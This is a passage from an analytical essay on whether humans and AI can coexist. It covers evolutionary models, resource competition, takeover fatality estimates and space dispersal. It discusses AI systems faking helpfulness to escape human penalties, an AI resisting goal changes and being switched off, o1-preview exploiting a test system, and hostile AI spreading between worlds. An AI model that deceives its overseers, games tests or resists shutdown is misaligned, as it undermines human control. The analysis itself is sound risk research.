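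Punishment works less well than reward, for the same reason. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed, and they misjudge one system in ten. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent. A penalty that removes less than about 12 per cent of a system's copies is too weak to matter. One that removes more than about 56 per cent favours the fakes, because people sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise good fakes.

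Alignment that people impose by restricting deployment also tends to wear off once the restrictions end, much as a weakened vaccine strain can recover its strength. If people no longer distinguish helpful systems from others, and helping makes fully aligned lineages shrink by 5 per cent relative to self-directed ones in each AI generation, they would fall to about 8 per cent of their former relative size after 50 AI generations, taken here to equal one human generation.

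Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eliminate the humans who judge AI systems, because judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. This part of their model seems too pessimistic about people, who can levy a tax to hire inspectors rather than rely on evolution to produce them.

### A need that can run out

So far *k*, the measure of AI's ability to look after itself, has stayed fixed. Lo and Zhao describe two ways for it to rise. The first is growth in the number of AI instances. The same repair crews must then serve more instances, so each gets less human help, and any capacity AI has of its own matters more. The second is investment. A lineage can put resources into its own repair systems instead of into serving people, and selection favours whichever gives more protection. With 95 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost of helping, one unit of resources spent on people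 brings nine units of protection. As long as self-repair brings fewer than nine, the favoured behaviour doesn't change, so people who watched only how helpful AI was would get no warning. Once self-repair brings more than nine, the aligned share drops straight to zero.

The change in AI's upkeep is easiest to see in research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

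Physical work is shifting to machines more slowly. Robots already carry wafers around chip factories, but engineers and technicians install, tune and repair the equipment. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, which has thousands of suppliers. Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators build the data centres. General-purpose robots may eventually do these jobs, but people still do almost all of them.

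People and software already share the work of repairing AI systems. Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work, but people still had to make the replacement parts. AI's ability to maintain itself is therefore high for restarting a program and close to zero for replacing a chip factory.

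This unevenness supports two opposite conclusions. The optimistic one is that production stops if any essential step is missing, so an AI that could do 99 per cent of the work would still need people for the last 1 per cent and would be foolish to harm them. The pessimistic one is that the last 1 per cent might need very few people. If an AI industry relied on only a million technicians, this dependence would give AI no reason to care about the other eight billion humans. The technicians would need food, hospitals and schools, so AI would also depend on the people who provided them, but machines could eventually do that work too. AI could come to depend on only a small group long before it stopped needing people altogether. Similarly, the virus in Shapiro and colleagues' experiment was good for its own hosts but not for others.

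### Institutions that need people

People may lose the protection of being needed by governments and companies before AI can manage without human help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human participation. Employers have to offer enough to get workers to turn up. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in the army, and they have to worry about strikes. People also steer these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over labour and thinking.

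This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each firm that replaces staff and each ministry that automates a department may have sensible reasons. The effects reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence as a result, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intends it.

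Oil states are a rough test because a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its taxpayers. Some political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less accountable, although others dispute the link. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to work, which would not be true of a fully automated state. Norway is therefore some evidence that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, but weaker evidence that they can survive when it doesn't need them at all.

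A common reply is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders don't have to be useful to receive dividends, and if AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, people could use them to watch over governments and companies more closely than they can now. Others expect voters to demand a share of the new wealth. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that replies like these move the problem from one institution to the next. Someone says the state will protect people in an automated economy, then says the culture or the economy will keep the state loyal. The ownership reply moves the problem to the state, because shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owners' rights.

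Usefulness cannot be the only thing that keeps institutions kind. Rich societies look after severely disabled children, who are not useful to the state and will never vote, because other people care about them. But nobody has seen a society in which everyone was in the children's position at once, and those who cared had no more leverage than those they cared for, so the example doesn't settle whether care would be enough there.

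The institutions that stop needing people might still belong to humans, at least on paper, so this danger isn't simply a contest between humans and AI. Moving to another planet wouldn't remove it, because a settlement there could automate its own government just as thoroughly.

### People who need AI

People can also become the more dependent side. The science writer Carl Zimmer describes an experiment by James Bull and Joel Sachs on two viruses, f1 and IKe, that shared bacterial hosts. Sharing was bad for both at first, but after 50 rounds f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as before and IKe 1,000 times as many, and the two sets of genes often travelled in one shell. By about round 20, however, IKe had lost the ability to make its own protein coat and relied on f1's.

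Lo and Zhao model human dependence on AI. In their model, people who keep up skills that don't rely on AI do slightly worse in ordinary times but are the only ones who reproduce when AI fails. Selection then favours an independent share of the population equal to the chance of such a failure in each human generation, divided by the disadvantage of independence in ordinary times. If the disadvantage is 30 per cent and the chance of failure is 6 per cent, a fifth of people stay independent. This share shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

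That affects control as well as safety, because people can restrict AI systems only if they can judge them and cope without them. Lo and Zhao assume that the strength of the penalties people can impose is proportional to the independent share. In one of their examples, AI stays compliant only if the independent share is above 40 per cent, which requires a failure risk above 12 per cent per generation. A society with more dependable AI would have too few independent people to keep it compliant. Their model uses reproduction as a crude stand-in for how people choose their skills, and a government could pay for a reserve of doctors, pilots and engineers who work without AI, as many countries pay for armies in peacetime, though it would have to keep paying through long periods when the reserve looked like a waste of money.

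Putting the two directions together gives four cases.

| | AI needs people | AI does not need people |
|---|---|---|
| **People need AI** | The collapse of either harms both | Only AI can threaten to withdraw its work |
| **People do not need AI** | Only people can threaten to withdraw their work | Neither loses anything when the other collapses |

Until recently the world was in the bottom left cell. It is moving towards the top left as people hand over more work. If machines learn to build and repair themselves, the next move is to the top right. People would then need AI for their food and medicine while AI needed nothing from them, and an AI that wanted something could stop supplying them instead of attacking. The side that can do without the other also has more bargaining power. To get from there to the bottom right, people would have to relearn skills they had given up.

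People who hope that mutual need will keep the peace usually have the top left cell in mind, and some proposals for a lasting partnership aim to keep humans and AI there. Mutual need gives each side a reason not to destroy the other, but no reason to treat the other better than the work requires. Butler guessed that machines would be kind to us because their existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". But people depend on chickens, and they keep more than 20 billion of them alive mostly to eat them or their eggs.

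## Competition for land, energy and matter

Unlike chickens, most of the animals that people have displaced supplied nothing people wanted. They threatened nobody, and they lost their habitat because farmers and builders wanted the land. If step 2 of the argument is right, much the same will happen to people, since AI could use their farmland, power and metals. Ecologists have a theory about when two species can live off the same resources. It is a better test of step 2 than dividing 100 units of land, because it allows for growth on both sides.

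### Two species in one tube

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when they shared a tube, one died out. The general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species that need the same scarce resource cannot coexist indefinitely in steady conditions. Gause also paired the losing species with a third one, and those two coexisted because their diets overlapped less. One fed mostly on bacteria floating in the liquid and the other on yeast at the bottom.

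The standard mathematical version is the Lotka–Volterra competition model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let *h* be the number of humans and *m* the amount of machinery. Alone, each grows until it reaches a capacity, *K*ₕ or *K*ₘ, which is the most that the available resources can support. Together, they grow like this:

human growth = *r* × *h* × (1 − (*h* + α × *m*)/*K*ₕ)

machine growth = *R* × *m* × (1 − (*m* + β × *h*)/*K*ₘ)

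Here *r* and *R* are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. α is how much human capacity one unit of machinery uses up, and β is how much machine capacity one unit of humans uses up.

A few humans can multiply in a world full of machines only if the machines leave something over, which requires α × *K*ₘ < *K*ₕ. By the same reasoning, a few machines can multiply in a world full of humans only if β × *K*ₕ < *K*ₘ. The two sides coexist stably when both conditions hold:

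α < *K*ₕ/*K*ₘ and β < *K*ₘ/*K*ₕ

If only one condition holds, the side that can still multiply when rare drives out the other. If neither holds, the side with a big enough head start wins.

Suppose the planet could support 100 units of humans or 1,000 units of machinery, and humans have no effect on machines, so β is zero. Machines then grow to 1,000 units whatever humans do, and a human head start doesn't change the outcome. Humans settle at 100 − 1,000α units, or die out if that is zero or less.

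| Human capacity used per machine unit (α) | Used by all 1,000 units | Humans left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

At an overlap of 0.5, machines use up everything people live on by the time they reach 200 units, a fifth of their final size. At 0.05, half the humans remain, but only if machine capacity does not change. If better technology raises that capacity to 2,000, people die out even at 0.05. A million machines orbiting another planet would take nothing from people.

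Strictly speaking, none of these outcomes is zero-sum. In the top row, the combined total of humans and machines rises from 100 to 1,000 while humans disappear, and machines gain nothing from their disappearance. Step 2 is therefore wrong about the sum, but the danger it describes remains, because one side can lose everything even as the total grows.

The model leaves out a lot. α could be negative, because machines that make fertiliser or cure diseases raise human capacity. Unlike *Paramecium*, people also own land and pass laws. The rule often fails in nature too. Dozens of plankton species share a few nutrients in the same water, partly because conditions change before any one species can outcompete the rest. This exception offers humans little reassurance, since a rival that grows fast enough can outcompete them before conditions change.

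### Deserts and orbit

Bardi, who wrote his essay with the AI model Claude, starts from Gause but expects the overlap to shrink by itself. The machines he describes run on solar power, so they compete with farms for sunlit ground, and he warns that humans "risk being paneled out". He compares this to trees and grass, which compete for light, though grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. He thinks there will also be places where machines cannot thrive. Solar panels do poorly in wet tropical forests, under monsoons and sea cloud, and beyond about 60° latitude. They do best in flat, dry deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

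Orbit would suit machines even better. Bardi compares 1,360 watts of continuous sunlight per square metre in space with an average of 200 watts at the best sites on the ground. Because minerals are limited, he expects AI to put its panels where each one produces the most power, which would leave most of the Earth's surface alone.

His figure for space is right if the satellites fly in orbits that avoid the Earth's shadow, as some near-polar ones do for most of the year. His figure for the ground is too low. The sunniest deserts receive about 300 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and 200 is closer to ordinary land. Space therefore offers four to five times as much sunlight as the best deserts, rather than seven. Bardi raises his ratio to between ten and fifteen without showing how. At any of these ratios, a panel in orbit that costs a hundred times as much as one in the Atacama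 still produces less energy for the money.

He gives no source or map for his land estimate. Its size is plausible, since forests alone cover about 30 per cent of ice-free land, but much of the land in his category is rainforest or lies in northern Siberia and Canada, where crops grow badly and few people live. Meanwhile, the plains of northern India and the American Midwest are flat, fairly sunny and close to power lines, as he thinks solar panels require. He also assigns the temperate and polar regions to people and some of the equatorial regions to machines. But by his own account the wet tropics are among the worst places for panels, and about 40 per cent of humanity lives in the tropics.

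The treeline is a doubtful comparison because trees cannot grow above it at all, whereas a solar panel in cloudy Ireland produces roughly half as much electricity as one in sunny Namibia. The difference is a reason to cover Namibia first, but it doesn't rule out covering Ireland later. Bardi accepts that machines could cover the poorer land, but argues that scarce minerals would limit their spread. Yet panels consist mainly of glass, silicon and aluminium, whose raw materials are among the most common in the Earth's crust. The scarcity argument is stronger for chips, which need rarer metals.

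Solar panels in deserts could still give people more time. Panels over the whole Sahara would generate about 500 terawatts, roughly 25 times the power humanity uses now. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take over a century to need that much, but one that doubled every year would need it in less than five years.

Even if everything goes as Bardi expects, people end up poor. Separation ends the competition for land, but AI mines whatever ores are left, and people recycle metal from the ruins of the present civilization. They get electricity from wind and geothermal heat, without fossil or nuclear fuel. They might have to go back to farming, in smaller numbers, and they never settle in space.

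Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and cut down their forests for timber and farms. Bardi uses the chimpanzee as an example of a happy separation, arguing that it survives because people have no wish to live in trees, but people can want its land without wanting to live as it does.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

If AI does move into space, the Earth becomes a tiny part of what it could use. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

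6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap for the Earth and give up only that much. Some people conclude that it would.

Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the small size of a sacrifice is no reason to make it. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, comes to $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. If he did, it would be because he wanted to, and his wealth would do little to explain it. The essay argues against the belief that an AI indifferent to people would spare them because the solar system is large. It does not try to prove that AI will be indifferent.

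Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example for him to choose. One put Arnault's charitable giving at around $100 million, or about 0.1 per cent of his wealth, a far larger share than humanity would ask for. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have. A third replied that humans are only one of countless things an AI could be generous to, and that people themselves set aside land for other species mostly where it was cheap. That last point fits the evidence that national parks tend to be on high, steep or remote ground.

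Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI need not choose between the Sun and the Earth's living things, because it can harvest both. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that square metre. This is roughly right for land, but it also means that burning all the plants and animals on land would yield little more energy than a week of sunlight there, and could be done only once. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a twentieth of a millisecond.

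Soares also argued that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thought the first would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. A commenter disagreed, estimating that even several AI guards for every human would use a trivial share of such an AI's resources.

Replying to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a very slight preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh such a small gain. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other minor concerns. He saw no good argument that AI would lack all such concerns. He put the chance that an AI takeover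 would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

Soares accepted that an AI might care a little about "something kinda like humans". He expected it to satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of humans, much as people who love wolves mostly keep dogs. He also stressed that his essay was about an AI with no concern for people, so he and Christiano were partly answering different questions.

Ryan Greenblatt quantified Christiano's side of the dispute in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Assuming that misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, 5 to the takeover itself, in which killing people might help AIs win or keep power, and 4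 to AIs that actively want people dead.

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive through the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, which would lose well under a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. An AI might accept this loss because its training left it with some concern for people. It might also do so in trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what they predict the other would reward. Trade of this kind is very speculative, and Soares said that a version of the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely.

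Greenblatt guessed that slight concern for people, from whatever source, is about 85 per cent likely and would fail to save them about a fifth of the time, which leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that it exists and is enough. A reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the result of the same calculation to about 10 per cent. So nearly all of their disagreement comes from one guess about the minds of systems that don't exist yet. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an answer on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares still call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

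### The first doublings

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so it would add almost nothing to the energy supply of an AI that already had the rest. But an AI at the start of its expansion would depend on the Earth, because it would need the ores, factories, power stations and cooling water here to build anything elsewhere. Mining companies similarly dig in Chile, although the asteroids contain far more metal, because Chile's ores are easier to reach.

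Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If industry kept doubling its power use, after 13 doublings it would use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and after another 31 it would use the Sun's whole output. During the first 13 doublings, the Earth makes up a large part of the resources within reach. After that, its share roughly halves with each doubling. Sparing people would therefore mean giving up a large share of those resources at first and a small share later, so people would have to survive the early period to benefit from the later one.

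A month's delay would hardly matter to a single AI with billions of years ahead of it, but it could be decisive in a race. If industry doubles every year, a builder who stops for a month to protect the Earth ends up about 6 per cent smaller than a rival who didn't. If it doubles every month, the careful builder ends up half the size. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, while Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for long fights over resources. Greenblatt lists an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases in which slight concern would not be enough. Another is an AI that values the next month so highly that even a short delay seems a serious loss.

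Heat from machines could do the damage even if no one wanted the land. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. To radiate more heat, the Earth has to become warmer. The table assumes that the energy comes from a source that adds heat to the Earth, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from orbit.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Added heat per square metre of the Earth | Rough effect |
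|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 watts | Very slight |
| 100 | 7 | 4 watts | As much warming as doubled carbon dioxide, about 3°C |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 watts | Close to a runaway greenhouse |
| 8,700 | 13 | 340 watts | As much heat as all incoming sunlight |

At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would rise 100-fold in about 156 years, so waste heat is a distant problem for a human economy. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same increase in less than seven years. Its waste heat would make the Earth unlivable well before machines had used up the planet's resources.

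Ground-based solar power adds less heat, because it mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels are darker than sand and absorb more sunlight, so using them on a large scale in deserts would still warm the Earth. Covering the whole Sahara would have perhaps half the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far.

Lovelock argued that humans and machines both need a cool planet, and this shared need gives people some protection. A sensible AI on the Earth would stop heating the planet before the oceans boiled. But long before that, an average warming of 10°C would make summers deadly in many of the places where people now live, while machines with bigger chillers could keep running. Heat also spreads around the planet, so each operator keeps the output of its own factories but shares the warming with everyone else. AIs that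 all preferred a cooler Earth might still overheat it unless they agreed on a limit.

Christiano considered climate damage from rapid industrialization both more plausible and much more important than a Dyson sphere. Greenblatt thinks such damage is also a reason that an AI that cared only slightly about humans might keep people alive without preserving the Earth. It could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than either, though he still estimates less than a billionth of what AI will eventually have.

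### Smaller wants or more room

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, published in December, Noah Smith (2025) writes that he isn't very afraid of a superintelligence because he thinks it would have little reason to kill anyone. The passages that Marginal Revolution quotes contain two proposals for lowering the risk further: let AI limit its own wants, and develop space faster so that AI has less reason to compete with people.

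Economists usually assume that people always want at least a little more of something. Smith argues that this need not be true of an AI that can rewrite its own utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. It could set the function so that it was already satisfied and become, in his words, "a harmless stoner". He thinks people are moving the same way, because consumption in rich societies has shifted from goods to services. The evidence for this is mixed. Some rich countries' use of some materials has levelled off, partly because they import goods made elsewhere, but the world extracts about three times as much material as in 1970.

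Yudkowsky had already argued in 2024 against relying on easygoing AI. He said that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argued that training rewards persistence, citing a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found an opening in the test system, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. He added that a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

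A further problem with letting AI choose its own contentment is that it would judge the change by the goals it already has. A father offered a pill that would make him happy and indifferent to his children would refuse it, because he cares about them now. An AI that wanted to build things would have a similar reason to refuse. Even one that accepted might gather resources to make sure nobody ever switched it off. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), an interview with Smith, Shapira recalls that the two had disagreed about whether an AI that wasn't programmed to be good would make itself harmless.

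Smith has since become more worried about AI, though not about competition for resources. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), his main fear is that a person will use AI to design and release deadly viruses, a danger that neither of his proposals would do much to address. He told Shapira that he put the chance of catastrophe, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilization, at about 10 per cent, and that he still thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to kill people.

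The second proposal is to make space easier to use, since it is far less hostile to computers and robots than to people. Companies are already trying to put data centres in orbit. Waste heat is a further reason to do this, besides scarcity, because a factory in space can radiate its heat without warming the Earth.

Whether room in space would draw machines away from the Earth depends on what limits their growth. Suppose an AI has 1,000 solar panels and cannot make more. If each one earns more in orbit, the AI will put all 1,000 there, as Bardi expects. But if factories can make as many panels as will pay for themselves, AI has reason to put panels both in orbit and on farmland. Soares's point that AI can harvest both then applies, and only a limit on land use or heat would keep the farmland free. Operators would lose less by obeying such a limit if they had cheap access to space, because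 they could expand there instead.

It would also have to come early. An industry that doubled its energy use every two years would reach 100 times today's level in about 13 years, so factories in space that took 20 years to build would be ready too late to prevent that warming.

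## What would count as a diaspora

Moving data centres into orbit might ease competition for land and cooling, but it would not be a diaspora. The machines would still serve customers on Earth and depend on Earth for spare parts, and anyone with a suitable missile could destroy them. Whether moving into space gives humans and AI separate futures depends on who leaves and how far they go.

### Who leaves

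Machines need no air, food or gravity, so the simplest plan is for them to leave and people to stay. Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* (2025) predicts that most superintelligent AIs will eventually move to the stars and leave the solar system to "organic humans", with a kind of embassy here for anyone who wants to follow as software. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined something similar, and Potapov wants AI to move its industry off Earth in stages. The Mindplex essay contrasts its hopeful prediction with that of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expects a war that kills billions. But he expects people to fight that war over whether to build such minds at all, so the machines would leave too late to prevent it.

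The plan also might not remove AI from Earth. Unlike a human emigrant, a program that moves to Mars can leave a copy running in Virginia, and people who still have chips and electricity can build another. For the machines to be gone, they would have to delete the copies they left behind, and a ban would have to prevent people on Earth from making new ones.

Even if humans are the ones who leave, nearly all of them will remain on Earth. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so ships would have to carry about 190,000 people a day off the planet just to stop it from rising. Settlement in space could therefore save the human species without protecting the eight billion people on Earth.

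In the remaining case, humans and machines both scatter and grow apart. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued for dispersal because of genetic engineering. In *The Sun, the Genome and the Internet* (1999), he expected humanity to divide into different species and thought it would be a disaster to let this happen without restraint. People would need room to explore the varieties of mind and body that their genes allow, and "one planet is not enough" for that, in a line the Foresight Institute reproduces from a Salon article.

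In a 1972 London lecture, which Michael McNeil later posted to an online newsgroup, Dyson discussed a prediction the physicist J. D. Bernal made in 1929. Bernal foresaw that humanity might split in two, with one branch remaking itself through technology and the other keeping to the old ways. On Dyson's reading, Bernal thought the split could happen without "intolerable strife" only if people dispersed into space.

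Dyson then divided the solar system by the resources in each region. Self-reproducing machines would use sunlight and rock near the Sun, where light is plentiful and water scarce. People would live on comets far from the Sun, where there is water but little light. Their communities would be small and far apart, among trees with leaves engineered for a vacuum. He estimated that the comets' combined surface area was at least a thousand times the Earth's.

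This is much like Gause's two surviving *Paramecium* species, which could share a tube because they ate different things. But Dyson assumed that the machines would be "obedient slaves" under permanent human control, and the strife he wanted to prevent was between kinds of people. He also expected affordable transport into space by about 2022. Distance would also widen the differences it was meant to make room for, because isolated populations diverge faster than mixed ones.

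The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf welcomes that drift. In a Nautilus extract from his book *The Giant Leap* (2025), he compares settlers around the solar system to the animals of the Galapagos. If they spread thinly enough, they might live as early humans did 100,000 years ago, when groups went for generations without influencing one another, and their descendants would be much harder to wipe out. Scharf concedes that interplanetary life would need communication and transport networks, which work against isolation, and that the whole idea may be too good to be true. His example also ended badly for most of those early groups, as one later spread across the world and only some of the others' genes remain.

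### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

In a 2024 paper, Garrett argues for sending people to other worlds. He contends that the threats from AI are greatest while humans and AI share one limited space, and ease once they no longer do. If AI destroyed the people on one world, those on the others could learn from the failure immediately. Remote outposts could also be used to test advanced AI without risking everyone.

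Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries, although AI will probably be an important tool for building one. Progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and AI can help to improve itself, but builders of rockets and habitats have to deal with energy, materials and the frailty of the human body. If every civilization in the galaxy develops AI this far ahead of space settlement, AI destroys almost all of them before they settle a second world. Garrett infers that a civilization typically sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

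He checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy are transmitting at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of suitable planets per star, by the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise there, and by *L*, the average number of years for which a civilization transmits. With optimistic values for everything except *L*, this becomes

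*N* = 0.01 × *L*

so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations at a time. That fits the fact that astronomers have detected none besides our own.

The fit is weak evidence, because Garrett took *L* from his AI scenario rather than from observation, and many other values fit equally well. The factor of 0.01 assumes that a technical civilization arises on one suitable planet in ten. As Garrett acknowledges, biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude lower. If the figure were one in a million and every civilization lasted a million years, *N* would still be only 0.1, so the sky would be silent even if AI had harmed no one.

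A few long-lived civilizations can also greatly raise the average lifetime. Suppose 99 civilizations in 100 last 150 years, and the other one settles several worlds and lasts a million years. The average is then about 10,000 years, and *N* is about 100. To keep the average below 200 years, no more than about one civilization in 20,000 can last that long. So few survivors would be surprising if settlement might come only a few decades too late. Detecting no signals wouldn't rule out an *N* of 100, because a hundred civilizations spread over the galaxy would typically be thousands of light years apart, and Garrett writes that signals like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars.

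Another objection, from the LessWrong discussion *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist, so it explains the silence only if it also dies or stays at home every time. The nuclear war in Garrett's paper would kill both sides, but the engineered virus he describes would leave behind a superintelligence, and he thinks machine civilizations would be especially good at spreading through the galaxy.

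These objections don't affect the question of whether AI is arriving faster than space settlement, because the answer depends on engineering on Earth rather than on aliens.

### How far they go

The table grades separation by distance. It assumes present-day rockets for the journeys to the Moon and Mars. For the journey to the nearest star, it assumes a ship travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light, which nobody can yet build. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, that trip would take about 75,000 years.

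| Where the other side lives | Signal, one way | Journey | Trade | Attack | Copying software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved zone on Earth | Under 0.2 seconds | Hours | Anything | Within minutes | Yes |
| Low Earth orbit | Under 0.02 seconds | Minutes to hours | Data, some cargo | Within minutes | Yes |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days | Data, a little cargo | Within days | Yes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months | Data, very costly cargo | Within months | Yes |
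| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 42 years | Data only | After decades | Yes, after 4.2 years |
| Beyond the cosmic horizon | Never arrives | Impossible | None | None | None |

Reserving deserts or other zones for machines would divide the land but not the air, so people would still feel the machines' waste heat. Moving the machines to orbit would solve the heat problem but add little distance, since a satellite 500 kilometres above London is closer to the city than Edinburgh is. Distance also reduces trade in goods sooner than it reduces the power to attack, because a weapon only has to reach its target, while cargo must also arrive cheaply and in good condition. A moderate distance could therefore cut the positive ties between humans and AI and leave much of the danger.

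Distance is a much weaker barrier to software than to bodies, because software can be transmitted at the speed of light. In 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits a second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored in one terabyte would take under four days to send. Human minds would be harder to send, even as software. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), Olson cites estimates that a brain holds hundreds of terabytes. Sending a 500-terabyte mind by the same laser would take five years, so carrying it as cargo would be faster.

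A program also can't reach a new place until somebody has brought a receiver and computers to run it on. A careful settlement could refuse to run any code from outside, but people on Mars would need computers to keep their air breathable, and they would want software updates and warnings from home.

This weakens Garrett's case for spreading out, because a hostile AI could reach survivors through the same links that let them learn from a failure elsewhere. Suppose that four worlds each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a hostile AI this century. If each AI can harm only its own world, the chance of losing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If a hostile AI on any world could transmit itself to the other three and take over there as well, the chance of losing all four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, about three times the risk on a single planet. The actual risk would lie between these figures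 and depend largely on how well each world guarded its receivers.

Communication delay isolates minds that think fast. Sending a question from Earth to Mars and getting an answer takes about 25 minutes at the average distance. For the machines Lovelock imagined, which think 10,000 times faster than people, that wait would feel like nearly six months. AI systems on different planets might grow apart long before the people there did.

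### Where contact ends

Distance stops software completely only when it is too great for light ever to cross. Space is expanding, apparently at an increasing rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. Nothing that people or machines do here from now on can affect anything beyond it. Travellers who go more than half that far can never return or get a message home.

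Olson works out how much of a spreading civilization would be out of touch with its home. He treats the limit, 16.6 billion light years by his figures, as a budget. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v*, and each message across the gap uses up another *R*. At half the speed of light, ships could eventually reach galaxies 8.3 billion light years away. The farthest colony that could still send one message home is at the distance where

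*R*/0.5 + *R* = 16.6

which is about 5.5 billion light years. Only 30 per cent of the volume that the ships could reach lies within that distance, so the colonies in the other 70 per cent could never tell their home galaxy that they existed. For ships close to the speed of light, the share is seven eighths.

This is separation in the strictest sense, but it wouldn't do much for people worried about AI. The settlers would need billions of years to get there. For billions of years after they left, a signal or a faster ship from home could still reach their destination, so the horizon would protect them only from whatever set out after that.

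Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in what astronomers call the Local Group, so no cosmic horizon will ever cut one part of it off from another. The nearest large galaxy outside the group will drift away, but Olson estimates that about 2,770 messages could pass back and forth before contact ended.

Ord expects groups of galaxies to lose contact in about 150 billion years. Until then, a war or a dangerous ideology could spread from one settlement to the next. After that, a disaster in one group could not reach another, and each might be freer to govern itself. He sees no physical reason to hurry, since waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Garrett's urgency comes entirely from the danger on Earth. These limits all depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, which Ord notes is not settled science.

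### Late 2026

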